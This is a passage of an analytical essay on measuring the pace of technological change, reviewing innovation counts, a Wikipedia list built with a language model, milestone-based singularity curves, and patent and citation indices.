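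### Innovations that nobody writes down

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and therefore meaningless as a measure. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) reports that Smart, Modis and Joseph Coates published replies arguing, among other things, that innovation is practically impossible to measure objectively and that adjusting for population distorts the results. Huebner published rebuttals in 2005 and 2006.

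Kavanagh and colleagues give an odd example of such a list, a set of 50 social inventions that two sociologists compiled in 1933, which included basketball, Esperanto, the passport and the League of Nations. A count of these items would reflect the sociologists' interests more than the pace of social change. Technological inventions are easier to identify, but a compiler still has to decide whether a new kind of engine counts as one invention, ten or none.

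Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought that innovation was becoming harder to see. A modern car depends on an enormous amount of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture, and hardly anyone would list those computations as inventions. Bailey illustrates Smart's point with a Model T and a Toyota Prius, which a historian might count as one innovation although the technologies under their hoods are very different. According to a forum post by stbalbach (2005) in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, Smart also suggested that people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies their needs. Another member replied that people would invent new needs.

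Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate, and that anything historians of technology fail to notice is "probably a minor event". But thousands of small improvements can make computing millions of times cheaper even if historians list none of them. And if most innovation is invisible, as Smart argues, a count can't show that it is accelerating either. Huebner allowed that his data might reflect a limit of the human brain instead of technology. In that case, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

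### A count from Wikipedia

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to compile a list more than six times as long as Bunch and Hellemans's. They started with every English Wikipedia article tagged as science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and used a Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to filter these by title and short description. They instructed it to remove people, companies, events, scientific theories, individual bridges and dams, and minor versions of products, such as "iPhone 13" but not "iPhone". When in doubt, it was to keep the article.

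The model then read the remaining articles and recorded when and where each technology first worked, what kind of inventor was responsible and what people used it for. If an article did not give the answer, the model could draw on its training. The economists removed 1,914 entries that were duplicates, fictional inventions or proposals that never worked. The final list has 54,079 innovations, from a prehistoric hunting weapon to the technologies of 1999. They stopped there because Wikipedia might not yet cover newer innovations fully, so the list can't be used to test Huebner's forecasts for 2018 or 2024.

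They checked a few famous inventions by hand and found the results reliable, but one of their examples looks wrong. The list dates the high-pressure steam locomotive to 1836, although Richard Trevithick ran one in Wales in 1804. A 32-year error has little effect on their main charts, which count innovations over the preceding 50 or 100 years, but it would matter for a claim about a particular decade.

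They also compared the list with patent applications from 1970 to 1999. Countries with many patents per person tended to have many Wikipedia innovations per person, and English-speaking countries did not have systematically more innovations than expected from their patents. Britain had about one Wikipedia innovation for every 1,000 patents, much like France, Germany and Italy. The United States had roughly three to seven for most of the period from 1960 to 1999, though Italy in the 1960s and the Netherlands in the late 1990s had more. These figures are evidence against a general bias towards English-speaking countries, but they don't rule out that Wikipedia's editors pay special attention to American inventions.

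Innovations per person rose greatly over the very long run. The world total climbed steeply from the eighteenth century onwards. The number per person also rose, then levelled off in the second half of the twentieth century as the population came to grow about as fast as the number of innovations.

The world figure combines very different national histories. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than a tenth of the world's people, produced half of all innovations. Around 1800, Britain's innovation was about ten times the average for innovating countries. Innovations per person have stagnated in Britain since the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth century, and they fell in France and Germany after the Second World War. In the United States, innovations per person have risen steadily for more than two hundred years.

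The economists also identify the 50-year period in which each of 13 countries produced the most innovations per person:

| Country | Best 50 years |
|---|---|
| Spain | 1450–1500 |
| France | 1868–1918 |
| Germany | 1880–1930 |
| United Kingdom | 1946–1996 |
| United States, Canada, Belgium, Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Italy, Russia, Japan | 1949–1999 |

The British entry shows that stagnation here means a long plateau, since Britain's best period was recent. France and Germany peaked much closer to Huebner's date.

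The count seems to measure something economically important. Countries that had produced more innovations in the previous decade later grew faster, and countries also grew faster after the leading innovator had produced more. A country can also prosper by using inventions from elsewhere. Japan's output per person rose about elevenfold between 1950 and 2000, although it produced relatively few innovations by this count.

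### Why the lists disagree

Although their main conclusions seem to conflict, both studies found more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and in both the rate per person had stopped rising by the end of the twentieth. They differ mainly about the years from 1873 to 1950, when the rate per person was already falling in Huebner's data but still rising in the Wikipedia data.

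Part of the difference comes from what they count. Bunch and Hellemans include scientific discoveries and single events such as shuttle flights. Buera and colleagues count kinds of technology and leave out theories and events. Huebner mentions Isaac Newton's calculus in explaining a high point in the seventeenth century, but calculus would not qualify for the Wikipedia list of technologies.

The space available may also affect the counts. World population almost quadrupled in the twentieth century, so a printed chronology would have needed almost four times as many entries per year at the century's end as at its beginning to keep the rate per person constant, but it had to fit all of history into one volume. Wikipedia has no such limit, and its volunteers can write an article about any minor device they remember, though few people remember the minor devices of 1780. A book is therefore likely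 to understate the growth in innovation, and Wikipedia to exaggerate it.

Ten of the 13 countries in the table had their best 50 years at the very end of the data. Either a real increase in innovation or recency bias would produce this pattern, and the patent checks can't distinguish between them because they compare countries within the late twentieth century, not one century with another. The declines in France and Germany are more convincing, since recency bias would have tended to hide them.

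The Wikipedia study's long counting periods also smooth out recent changes. Its last figure for the world covers the half-century up to 1999, so a fall that began in the 1990s would hardly show. The study also counts each innovation once, whether it is the transistor or an obscure gadget, so many minor inventions can mask a shortage of major ones. Researchers who weight patents by quality are trying to fix this.

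Researchers could run a similar test on the Wikipedia list by keeping only the innovations that appear in many language editions, or that many later technologies depend on, and raising the threshold step by step. If the peak moved back towards 1900 as the minor entries disappeared, recency bias would be the more likely explanation for the late rise. The number of language editions would be the fairer threshold, because counting dependent technologies would favour old inventions, as it does in Smil's case for the 1880s.

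## Measuring the gaps between historical milestones

Counting only the most important inventions leaves a few dozen turning points, such as farming, writing, printing and the steam engine. Most centuries have none, so counting them per year makes little sense. Researchers can instead measure the time between turning points, since shorter gaps mean faster change. Those using this method have put the steam engine and the Internet on the same curve as the first stars and the first mammals. Several found that the curve reaches either infinity or a peak within a few decades of the present.

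### From a list of dates to a rate

Theodore Modis, the physicist and business forecaster who commented on Huebner's count, published the best-known milestone series in 2002. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) explains how he merged 13 sources, including a list from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, into 28 milestones. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates together to 1995. Most milestones are clusters of events with an average date. One covers the Renaissance, the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method. Averaging moves some events far from their actual dates. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago instead of 66 million.

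The pace after each milestone is one divided by the gap that follows:

rate = 1 / (years until the next milestone)

Modis puts the industrial revolution at about 1775 and the cluster of electricity, radio, cars and modern physics at 1900. The gap of 125 years gives a rate of 0.008 milestones a year. The next cluster, with nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, came 50 years later, which raises the rate to 0.02.

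He reads this rate as a measure of complexity, by which he means roughly how hard the world is to describe. He defines a milestone's importance, I, as the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the length of the calm that follows, ΔT. Rearranged, this gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

He then assumes that the greatest milestones are all equally important. With I constant, the gaps alone determine how much complexity each one added.

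This assumption has the odd implication that the Internet added almost 200 times as much complexity as farming, because the latest version of his list puts 5,422 years between farming and the next milestone but only 28 between the Internet and the next. One could equally assume that every milestone adds the same complexity, which would make farming almost 200 times as important as the Internet. The dates are the same either way, so they can't show which assumption is better.

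### One list, three curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "Countdown to Singularity" charts plot the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil called the trend exponential and, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes, extended it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human tools, to a singularity in the mid-2040s. He took that date from computing trends and never calculated one from the milestones.

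Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University in Moscow, did calculate one. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), he turned Modis's gaps into rates, leaving out the Big Bang as Kurzweil had, and searched for the end date that let a simple curve pass as close as possible to the points. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.999. This rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves, so it is a hyperbola and reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil drew a hyperbola a few pages after his countdown chart, to explain what a mathematical singularity is, without noticing that it was the same curve.

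In the year 29, with 2,000 years to go, the formula gives about one great shift per thousand years. In 1829, with 200 years to go, it gives about one per century. At the start of 2026 it gives one every year and a half, and in 2028 it gives two per year. The table compares the formula with the most recent gaps in the list.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years until the next | Years by the formula |
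|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2900 BCE | 2,470 | 2,400 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 440 BCE | 997 | 1,200 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 124 |
| Electricity, cars, modern physics | 1900 | 50 | 63 |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, DNA | 1950 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | – | 17 |

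The formula follows the trend but misses several gaps by about a fifth. These errors barely lower R² because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years, and on a logarithmic scale that wide, any curve within 25% of every point will score above 0.99. The score is therefore good evidence that the gaps shrink in a regular way, but much weaker evidence for the year 2029.

Modis himself fitted an exponential and a logistic curve, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of its date. On that axis, an exponential curve makes each gap shorter than the last by a constant factor, about 2.1 according to his figures. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite time, as in the example of doublings that all fit into 200 years. In calendar time, Modis's exponential is therefore a kind of hyperbola too, with infinitely many milestones before about 2021. Korotayev's formula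 has the same property, with each gap about half as long as the one before. Much of the disagreement over whether the trend is exponential or hyperbolic comes from the choice of axis.

Modis preferred the logistic curve, in which the gaps shrink, reach a minimum and then lengthen again, to the exponential, in which they keep shrinking. The logistic implied that the rate of change would soon decline. The two curves fitted his data about equally well except at the last point, so his choice rested largely on the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995, where the exponential implied a gap of about 29 years.

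Modis also argues from theory that the complexity of the human world must peak. Entropy, a measure of disorder, always increases in a closed system, but complexity rises and then falls. A cup of coffee is easy to describe when the cream lies on top and when it has mixed in completely, but complicated while the cream is swirling. But the Earth is not a closed system, since it receives energy from the sun, and Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe an open one. Even if complexity must fall eventually, the argument gives no reason to expect the peak in this century instead of millions of years from now.

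### Panov's independent list

The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at almost the same time, without knowing of Modis's work, and presented his results in 2003. Korotayev found no source in common between the two men's references. Panov lists 20 turning points, which he calls biospheric revolutions, starting with the origin of life. He includes the collapse of the communist bloc and combines steam and electricity into a single revolution of the 1830s. The lists agree on both name and date for only one entry, the origin of life. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and few of them match.

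Korotayev nevertheless found that nearly the same formula fits Panov's list:

rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The R² was again 0.999. He had many complaints about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and he writes that he began to take their work seriously only after seeing this agreement.

The agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the pattern, but it is weaker evidence against biases that the two compilers shared. Both were scientists writing around 2000 who relied on standard divisions of the past. For example, five of Panov's entries are the beginnings of geological eras and periods. Geologists divide recent time more finely than remote time, partly because more of the recent rock and fossils survive, so a list built on their divisions will tend to show shrinking gaps.

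The two-year difference between the dates also makes them look more precise than they are. Panov had calculated 2004 from the same list. He assumed that each phase of history is shorter than the last by the same factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and worked out when the phases would shrink to nothing. Two reasonable methods therefore gave dates 23 years apart. Korotayev admits in a footnote that the close match between his own dates involves a good deal of coincidence.

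The estimated end date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, which historians have had the least time to agree on. Moving the date from 2027 to 2077 changes the formula's gap after the invention of writing by about 1%, but more than doubles the gap after 1991. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, consider a reliable estimate almost impossible. They cite a calculation with the population version of the curve, in which Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead and Napoleon one about 30 years ahead.

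They also offer a mechanism that could make the acceleration real. Suppose that each new thing combines things that already exist, as a printing press combines a screw press, ink and metal type. With M existing elements, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with M. If a fixed fraction of them succeeds, and longer combinations succeed less often, then

dM/dt ≈ ν × e^(βM)

where ν sets the speed and β depends on how often combinations succeed. Each new element raises the rate by a constant percentage, so the gap until the next one shrinks by a constant factor. This is the pattern in both lists.

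The infinity appears only because the equation treats time and milestones as continuous. If elements arrive in whole numbers at separate time steps, the count grows explosively but stays finite at every date. Bellina and colleagues knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assumed that any combination of existing elements could matter. Their work therefore shows only that recombination could produce such a pattern.

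### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He does not believe his formula's literal prediction that technological change will speed up by several orders of magnitude before then.

His main reason is world population, which for centuries followed a curve of the same form that would have reached infinity at almost the same date. In the early 1970s, decades before that date, population growth left the curve and began to slow. Korotayev also thinks the two curves have a common cause: more people produce more inventions, which make it possible to feed more people. If so, the milestones should slow down once population growth does. He thinks they had already begun to slow a few decades before the singularity dates.

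The formula contains no inflection, because a hyperbola accelerates until it reaches infinity. Korotayev takes the slowdown from the population data and from separate studies of slowdowns in science and economic growth, including Huebner's. Bellina and colleagues similarly criticize this whole way of reading such curves, because the equations leave out scarce resources and other outside limits that would cause a slowdown. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is therefore practically useless for predicting when the slowdown will come. The link between population and invention also depends on people doing the inventing, which is less true now that AI systems do some of it.

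Others have interpreted the same kind of curve differently. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a real turning point near the middle of this century, after which history could take several paths. Sergey Grinchenko calculated that a singularity occurred in 1981 and regards the period since then as one of deceleration. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a book they edited on the subject. Its contributors variously see a coming technological singularity, a logistic curve or no pattern.

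Korotayev's use of the dates has also changed. In 2018, he used the years 2027 to 2029 as a sign that the pace would slow. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by those years at close to one and expect it to begin an era of technological singularity. The two readings are compatible only if an inflection in the old pattern can also be the start of a new one, and the milestone data provide no evidence on whether it can.

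### How the forecasts have fared

Because Modis published dates for individual milestones, his forecasts are easier to check. His two curves gave these dates for the next five:

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

About twenty years after his original study, Modis wrote that the world had seen many small milestones since the 1990s but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He counted this as five failures for the exponential and concluded that change had reached its maximum. As corroboration, he cited a 2011 article by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* They studied profound social changes over shorter periods, whether technology or people's other activities drove them.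 Their work is useful because it doesn't depend on milestones involving galaxies and dinosaurs, but it supports the general idea of a slowdown, not his particular dates.

For 2033, Modis suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and biological engineering, perhaps with a human landing on Mars. Boyer's earlier list ended more gloomily, with two undated future milestones: human activities devastate other species and the environment, and humans disappear.

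In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), Modis accepts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and the printing press, and dates it to 2023. This is ten years before his logistic forecast and fourteen years after his exponential one, so neither forecast was very accurate, though the logistic came closer.

He also rebuilt the list to cover only human history, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He combined the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, Boyer's 25 milestones, 25 that he had written with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A few scientists suggested additions. He grouped the resulting 128 events into 14 milestones. A logistic fit to these puts the next milestone in 2052, or in 2050 when he kept only the 56 events that appeared at least twice. He expects the following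 milestone 35 to 40 years later.

Modis's grouping of the events favours a regular pattern. He sorted them into periods that grow geometrically longer towards the past, so that 700,000 years would fit on one chart. In the version with 56 events, all the events in a period are combined into a single milestone with an average date, so the spacing of the milestones partly reflects the spacing of the periods. The use of ChatGPT adds little independent evidence, because it learned from the same kinds of histories and timelines that earlier compilers used.

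Modis concludes that complexity is at its peak and about to decline. But in his new list, every gap is shorter than the one before it, and the last four are 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The decline therefore appears only in the future part of the fitted curve, as with Huebner's bell curve. However, the gaps have recently been shrinking less quickly. If AI systems bring about another change of the same size before 2050, the case for a peak in our time will be much weaker.

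Korotayev's hyperbola can be tested similarly. Starting from 1995 and applying the formula one gap at a time gives milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. By Modis's standard, only one came. A defender of the formula could count several from AI alone. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, in 2020 OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, and in 2024 it released the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering. For 2026, the defender could cite the achievements in mathematics and biology that Clark listed for the International Monetary Fund.

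To be consistent, the admirer would have to split the older clusters as well. Nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA would become three milestones instead of one, and the wheel and writing would become two. This would change every gap, the curve and its end date. Unless forecasters define how large a milestone must be before looking at the dates, almost any outcome can count as a success or a failure.

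### A pattern in history or in memory

Recency bias is the simplest alternative explanation. Modis's new list shows how it could work. He groups the wheel, writing, bronze, the pyramid at Giza and the laws of Hammurabi into one milestone, dated to about 2650 BCE, although writing is some 1,500 years older than Hammurabi's laws. He lists four separate milestones for the last 130 years. To someone living in Babylon, bronze and written law might have seemed as different as nuclear energy and the Internet seem now.

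Modis raised this objection himself in 2012, writing that people remember fewer events the further back they look, and that this alone would be enough to explain the pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was.

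He answers that events of the very highest importance are likely to be remembered for a long time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out the opposite error of counting too many recent events. Modis replies that people recognised most milestones instantly, and nuclear energy even in advance. The failed 1948 forecast that Edgerton quotes shows that nuclear energy is a poor example.

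A more exact version of the objection uses the Weber–Fechner law, a nineteenth-century account of perception which holds that people notice relative differences more than absolute ones. Someone who can just feel 5 grams added to 100 grams needs about 50 grams added to a kilogram to feel a difference. If people perceive the past in the same way, ten years a century ago seem as long as a hundred years a millennium ago. A historian will then divide the past into periods that get longer in proportion to their distance from the present.

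Suppose that a compiler in the year 2000 follows this habit exactly and picks one event from 400 years ago, one from 200, one from 100 and one from 50. The gap after the event 400 years ago is 200 years, so the rate is 1/200, which equals 2/400. The gap after the event 200 years ago is 100 years, so the rate is 2/200. The whole list follows the formula

rate = 2 / (2000 − t)

This is almost Korotayev's formula, with a perfect fit and a singularity in the year of compilation. Choosing events in this way could produce it even if important events had happened at a constant rate. A compiler in 1900 with the same habit would find a singularity in 1900. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this criticism of Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). Kurzweil had plotted fifteen lists by different people to show that he had not picked convenient events, but combining lists does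 not remove a habit that all their compilers share.

Other series have the same form. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, report that the physicist Sergei Kapitza found the epochs of human history to be about equally long on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber measured time in lifetimes of 80 years. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before an end point around 2040, the bow and arrow 256 before it, and farming 128. He allowed an error of about 10% on each date. His list follows the compiler's rule from the example above, with 2040 in place of 2000.

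Korotayev answers the objection in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (Korotayev, 2020). He accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbola, but argues that the hyperbola in these lists comes mainly from real acceleration. If it came from perception alone, the fitted singularity should fall at the compiler's present. Modis took 2000 as his present and the fit gave 2029, which supports Korotayev. The difference isn't decisive, because a cautious compiler who leaves out the newest events will lengthen the last gaps and push the fitted date later.

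As evidence from outside the lists, he compares the milestone rate with world population in human times and finds a correlation of 0.997, reported in the slides for *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2022). The correlation is 0.992 for a separate series that includes only technological turning points. He also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor by which the gaps shrank. These results fit the theory that more people produce more inventions.

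But population and the milestone rate both follow a hyperbola with nearly the same end date, and any two such series will correlate almost perfectly, whether the milestone rate reflects real events or the habits of whoever compiled the list. Fomin's result has the same weakness. If the gaps shrink in proportion to the time remaining, and population grows in inverse proportion to it, the gaps must shrink by the same factor as population grows.

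Population growth also can't explain the older part of the curve, which covers a time before there were humans to invent anything. Yet the formula that fits the steam engine and the transistor also fits the first mammals and the first flowers. Korotayev sees this as a sign of a general law of evolution. But natural selection and engineering work in very different ways, so it would be surprising if they followed one curve without a break. The same people chose the milestones in both halves of the list, and the single curve may reflect their choices.

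Milestone lists compiled in other centuries would be the best way to test whether the acceleration is real or comes from how people remember the past. If it is real and converging on the 2020s, a good list from 1900 should point to roughly the same date as a modern one, whereas if it comes from perception, the 1900 list should point to the early twentieth century. Henry Adams's phases of thought are the closest to such a list, but his rule for their lengths was arbitrary, and he gave two end dates, 1921, which supports the perception explanation, and about 2025, which supports real acceleration.

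## Patents and scientific papers as measures of pace

A milestone list holds a few dozen events chosen long afterwards. Patents and scientific papers are dated when they appear, and there are tens of millions of them, so researchers can follow the pace of invention year by year without deciding in advance which inventions mattered. But a plain count gives the telephone the same weight as an improved oil-lamp cover. To correct for this, some researchers compare the wording of each patent with earlier and later ones, and others check whether later work cites a paper but not the work it built on. The wording of American patents suggests three fast periods, the latest beginning in 1985, while citations suggest a long decline, though researchers dispute its size.

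### Why raw patent counts mislead

A patent is a legal right, so the number of patents depends on the law as well as on inventors. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, describes how loose the early English system was. Some patents from before 1700 were closer to grants of monopoly than to rewards for invention. Until 1734 an inventor could register a patent without a written description, and even after that nobody checked thoroughly whether the invention worked. Other inventors kept valuable techniques secret, so they never appear in the record.

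Patent counts also depend on the price of a patent. In 1852 Parliament cut the initial cost of a British patent from more than £100 to £25, and within two years inventors were taking out several times as many, without a matching rise in inventiveness. Counts also change because industries take up patenting at different times, as software companies did in recent decades.

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a plain count, US patents per person stayed roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped until 1980 and then rose sharply. Huebner, who counted only patents issued to American residents, put the peak at 1916. In both series, the decades of the transistor, the contraceptive pill and the Moon landing appear as a slump.

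Applicants worldwide filed a record 3.7 million patent applications in 2024, according to IESE Business School's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026). Most patents attract few citations and barely move their owners' share prices. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, however, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research input than they did four decades ago. If this were because each patent now covers a smaller advance, a given increase in patents should bring less productivity growth than it used to, but they found that the relationship had held fairly steady.

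The usual correction is to weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it. This works badly over long periods because the US Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A five-year-old's 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing had eleven. Some of the swing patent's citations came from patents on DNA-binding proteins, and examiners had added many of its citations.

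### Finding breakthroughs in the wording

Kelly and colleagues (2021) identified breakthrough patents using only the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They defined a breakthrough as a patent that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

One method of comparing patents starts by giving more weight to words that appear often in a patent but appeared rarely in earlier ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of patents later repeated. A standard weighting would treat the phrase as common and miss what was new about the motor. So when the method compares two patents, it weights words by how rare they were at the time of the earlier one.

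The comparison gives each pair of patents a similarity between 0, for no words in common, and 1, for the same words in the same proportions. The average pair scores about 0.1. They then add up a patent's similarities to all patents from the previous five years and, separately, to all those from the next ten:

importance = total similarity to later patents / total similarity to earlier patents

Suppose that inventors filed 1,000 patents in the five years before a given patent and 2,000 in the ten years after. If its average similarity to each group is 0.1, the totals are 100 and 200, and its importance is 200/100, or 2. A more original patent might have an average similarity of 0.05 to the earlier group and 0.15 to the later one. Its totals are 50 and 300, and its importance is 6.

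The ordinary patent scores 2 only because the later period is twice as long, and it would score higher if patenting were growing quickly. To remove such effects, Kelly and colleagues subtract the average score of all patents issued in the same year. They call a patent a breakthrough if its adjusted score is in the top 10% across the whole 170 years. The index is the number of breakthroughs each year divided by the US population.

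| Wave | Leading fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Electricity, communications, railways | Telephone, electric light |
| 1920–1935 | Chemicals, electricity | Plastics |
| 1985–2010 | Computing, communications, genetics | Computer networks, methods of copying DNA |

The dates of the waves are approximate. The same paper dates the first wave to the 1870s but credits electricity and transport with driving the index in the 1880s, the decade Smil singles out. Hanlon's golden quarter, from 1945 to 1971, falls in the trough between the second and third waves. Some patents from those years score highly, including Enrico Fermi's on nuclear reactors, the first oral contraceptive and Robert Noyce's microchip, but there were fewer breakthroughs per person than in the waves on either side.

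Kelly and colleagues tested their measure on about 250 famous patents. On average, these scored higher than 74% of all patents on the measure but higher than only 54% on citations, even though the citations had had much longer to accumulate. The gap narrows to 78% against 69% when each patent is compared only with others from its own year, so much of the measure's advantage lies in comparing different periods, which a measure of pace has to do. The measure also badly underrated some famous patents, such as those for pasteurisation and Morse code, which both ranked in the bottom fifth.

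The index also correlates with later economic growth. When it was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth over the next ten years was 0.5% to 2% higher.

However, if every patent of 1880 was unusually important, the adjustment hides this by subtracting the year's average. Because the threshold is the same for all years, the index equals patents per person multiplied by the share of patents that qualify as breakthroughs. Patents per person were flat or falling during the first two waves, so those waves must come from a higher share of breakthroughs. Patents per person rose steeply after 1980, so part of the latest wave may reflect only that increase.

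### Older patents and newer language models

The method depends on counting words, and two patents can describe the same idea in different words. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares word counting with newer language models, which represent the meaning of a whole passage. In one test, people judged which of two pairs of patents from 1880 to 1920 was more alike. Word counting agreed with them only weakly, with an R² of 0.12, while the best model reached 0.38.

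When Ganguli and colleagues recalculated the breakthrough index with that model, the recent rate was still higher than in earlier decades, but the rise looked less unusual by historical standards. The choice of method mattered far more for the simpler question of whether patents from the same year had become more alike. Word counting showed similarity rising sharply until the 1950s, while the model showed it falling for more than a century.

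Legal records support the model. On 14 February 1876, Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. The US Patent Office called such a clash an interference and held proceedings to decide who had invented first. Ganguli and colleagues estimated 2.71 interferences per 100 patents between 1864 and 1901, but only 0.05 between 1998 and 2014. The later paper *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this 98% drop to inventors moving apart as the range of possible inventions grows. Interferences, like patents, are a product of patent law, so changes in procedure and in lawyers' habits could account for some of the drop, but its size is hard to reconcile with patents becoming more alike.

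Slow drift in language affects the breakthrough index less than it affects a trend in average similarity, because each score spans only fifteen years and the drift largely cancels out. The index's dates for the waves are therefore more trustworthy than its ranking of them.

Koschnick tested the method on historical English material and found that it "loses all predictive power", mainly because spelling varied and writers used more abstract terms. He had only short descriptions of the patents, about 25 words each, whereas Kelly and colleagues had full documents in more standardized language. His result therefore doesn't overturn the waves found in the American data, but it does mean the index can't simply be extended back to the start of the industrial revolution. Koschnick instead trained a language model on early English texts, but the correlation between a patent's score and its later citations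 was still only 0.02 for 1720 to 1799 and 0.07 for 1800 to 1841.

### Comparing countries instead of years

Researchers can also account for changes in patent law by comparing several patent offices. If the United States makes patents easier to get, filings there will rise for everyone, but German inventors will not file more in London and Tokyo as a result. *Mapping Technological Trajectories* (Bergeaud, Gozen and Van Reenen, 2026) applies this idea to patents from 1836 to 2016. It treats a rise in a country's patenting as a sign that the country has become better at innovating if the rise appears in many offices and lasts.

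Patents show the familiar pattern in which Britain declines relative to the others, the United States and Germany rise, and Japan and China follow. Patent-based estimates of each country's technological path cover France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States since 1902, and 40 countries since 1960. These estimates correlated strongly with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. They correlated less strongly with output per hour and capital per worker, as one would expect if patents reflect new techniques more than investment in existing ones.

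This is good evidence that sustained patenting measures something real, and it covers more than a century. It is weaker evidence of the worldwide pace of technological change, because a method that identifies when one country pulls ahead of others will miss an acceleration that all of them share.

### The disruption index

The best-known measure of quality for scientific papers, the disruption index, uses citations differently. It depends on whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite the work it built on. The paper has apparently replaced that earlier work if later papers cite it alone, and added to it if they cite both.

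Suppose that a paper on batteries cites two earlier studies. Over the next five years, six papers cite the battery paper but neither of the earlier studies, two cite the battery paper and at least one of the studies, and two cite only the studies. The index is

(6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4

Scores can range from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, according to *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). Li, Lin and Wu also drew on a survey of 20 scientists, who named papers that had either overturned or developed existing knowledge. The papers that overturned knowledge averaged 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and those that developed it averaged −0.011.

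The score also depends on citation habits that have nothing to do with a paper's content. If the battery paper had also cited a popular statistics textbook, and 90 otherwise unrelated papers had cited the textbook too, the denominator would rise from 10 to 100 and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.04.

### Did disruption really decline?

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that the average disruption index had been falling for decades. Newspapers and economists took the result as a sign that science was slowing down.

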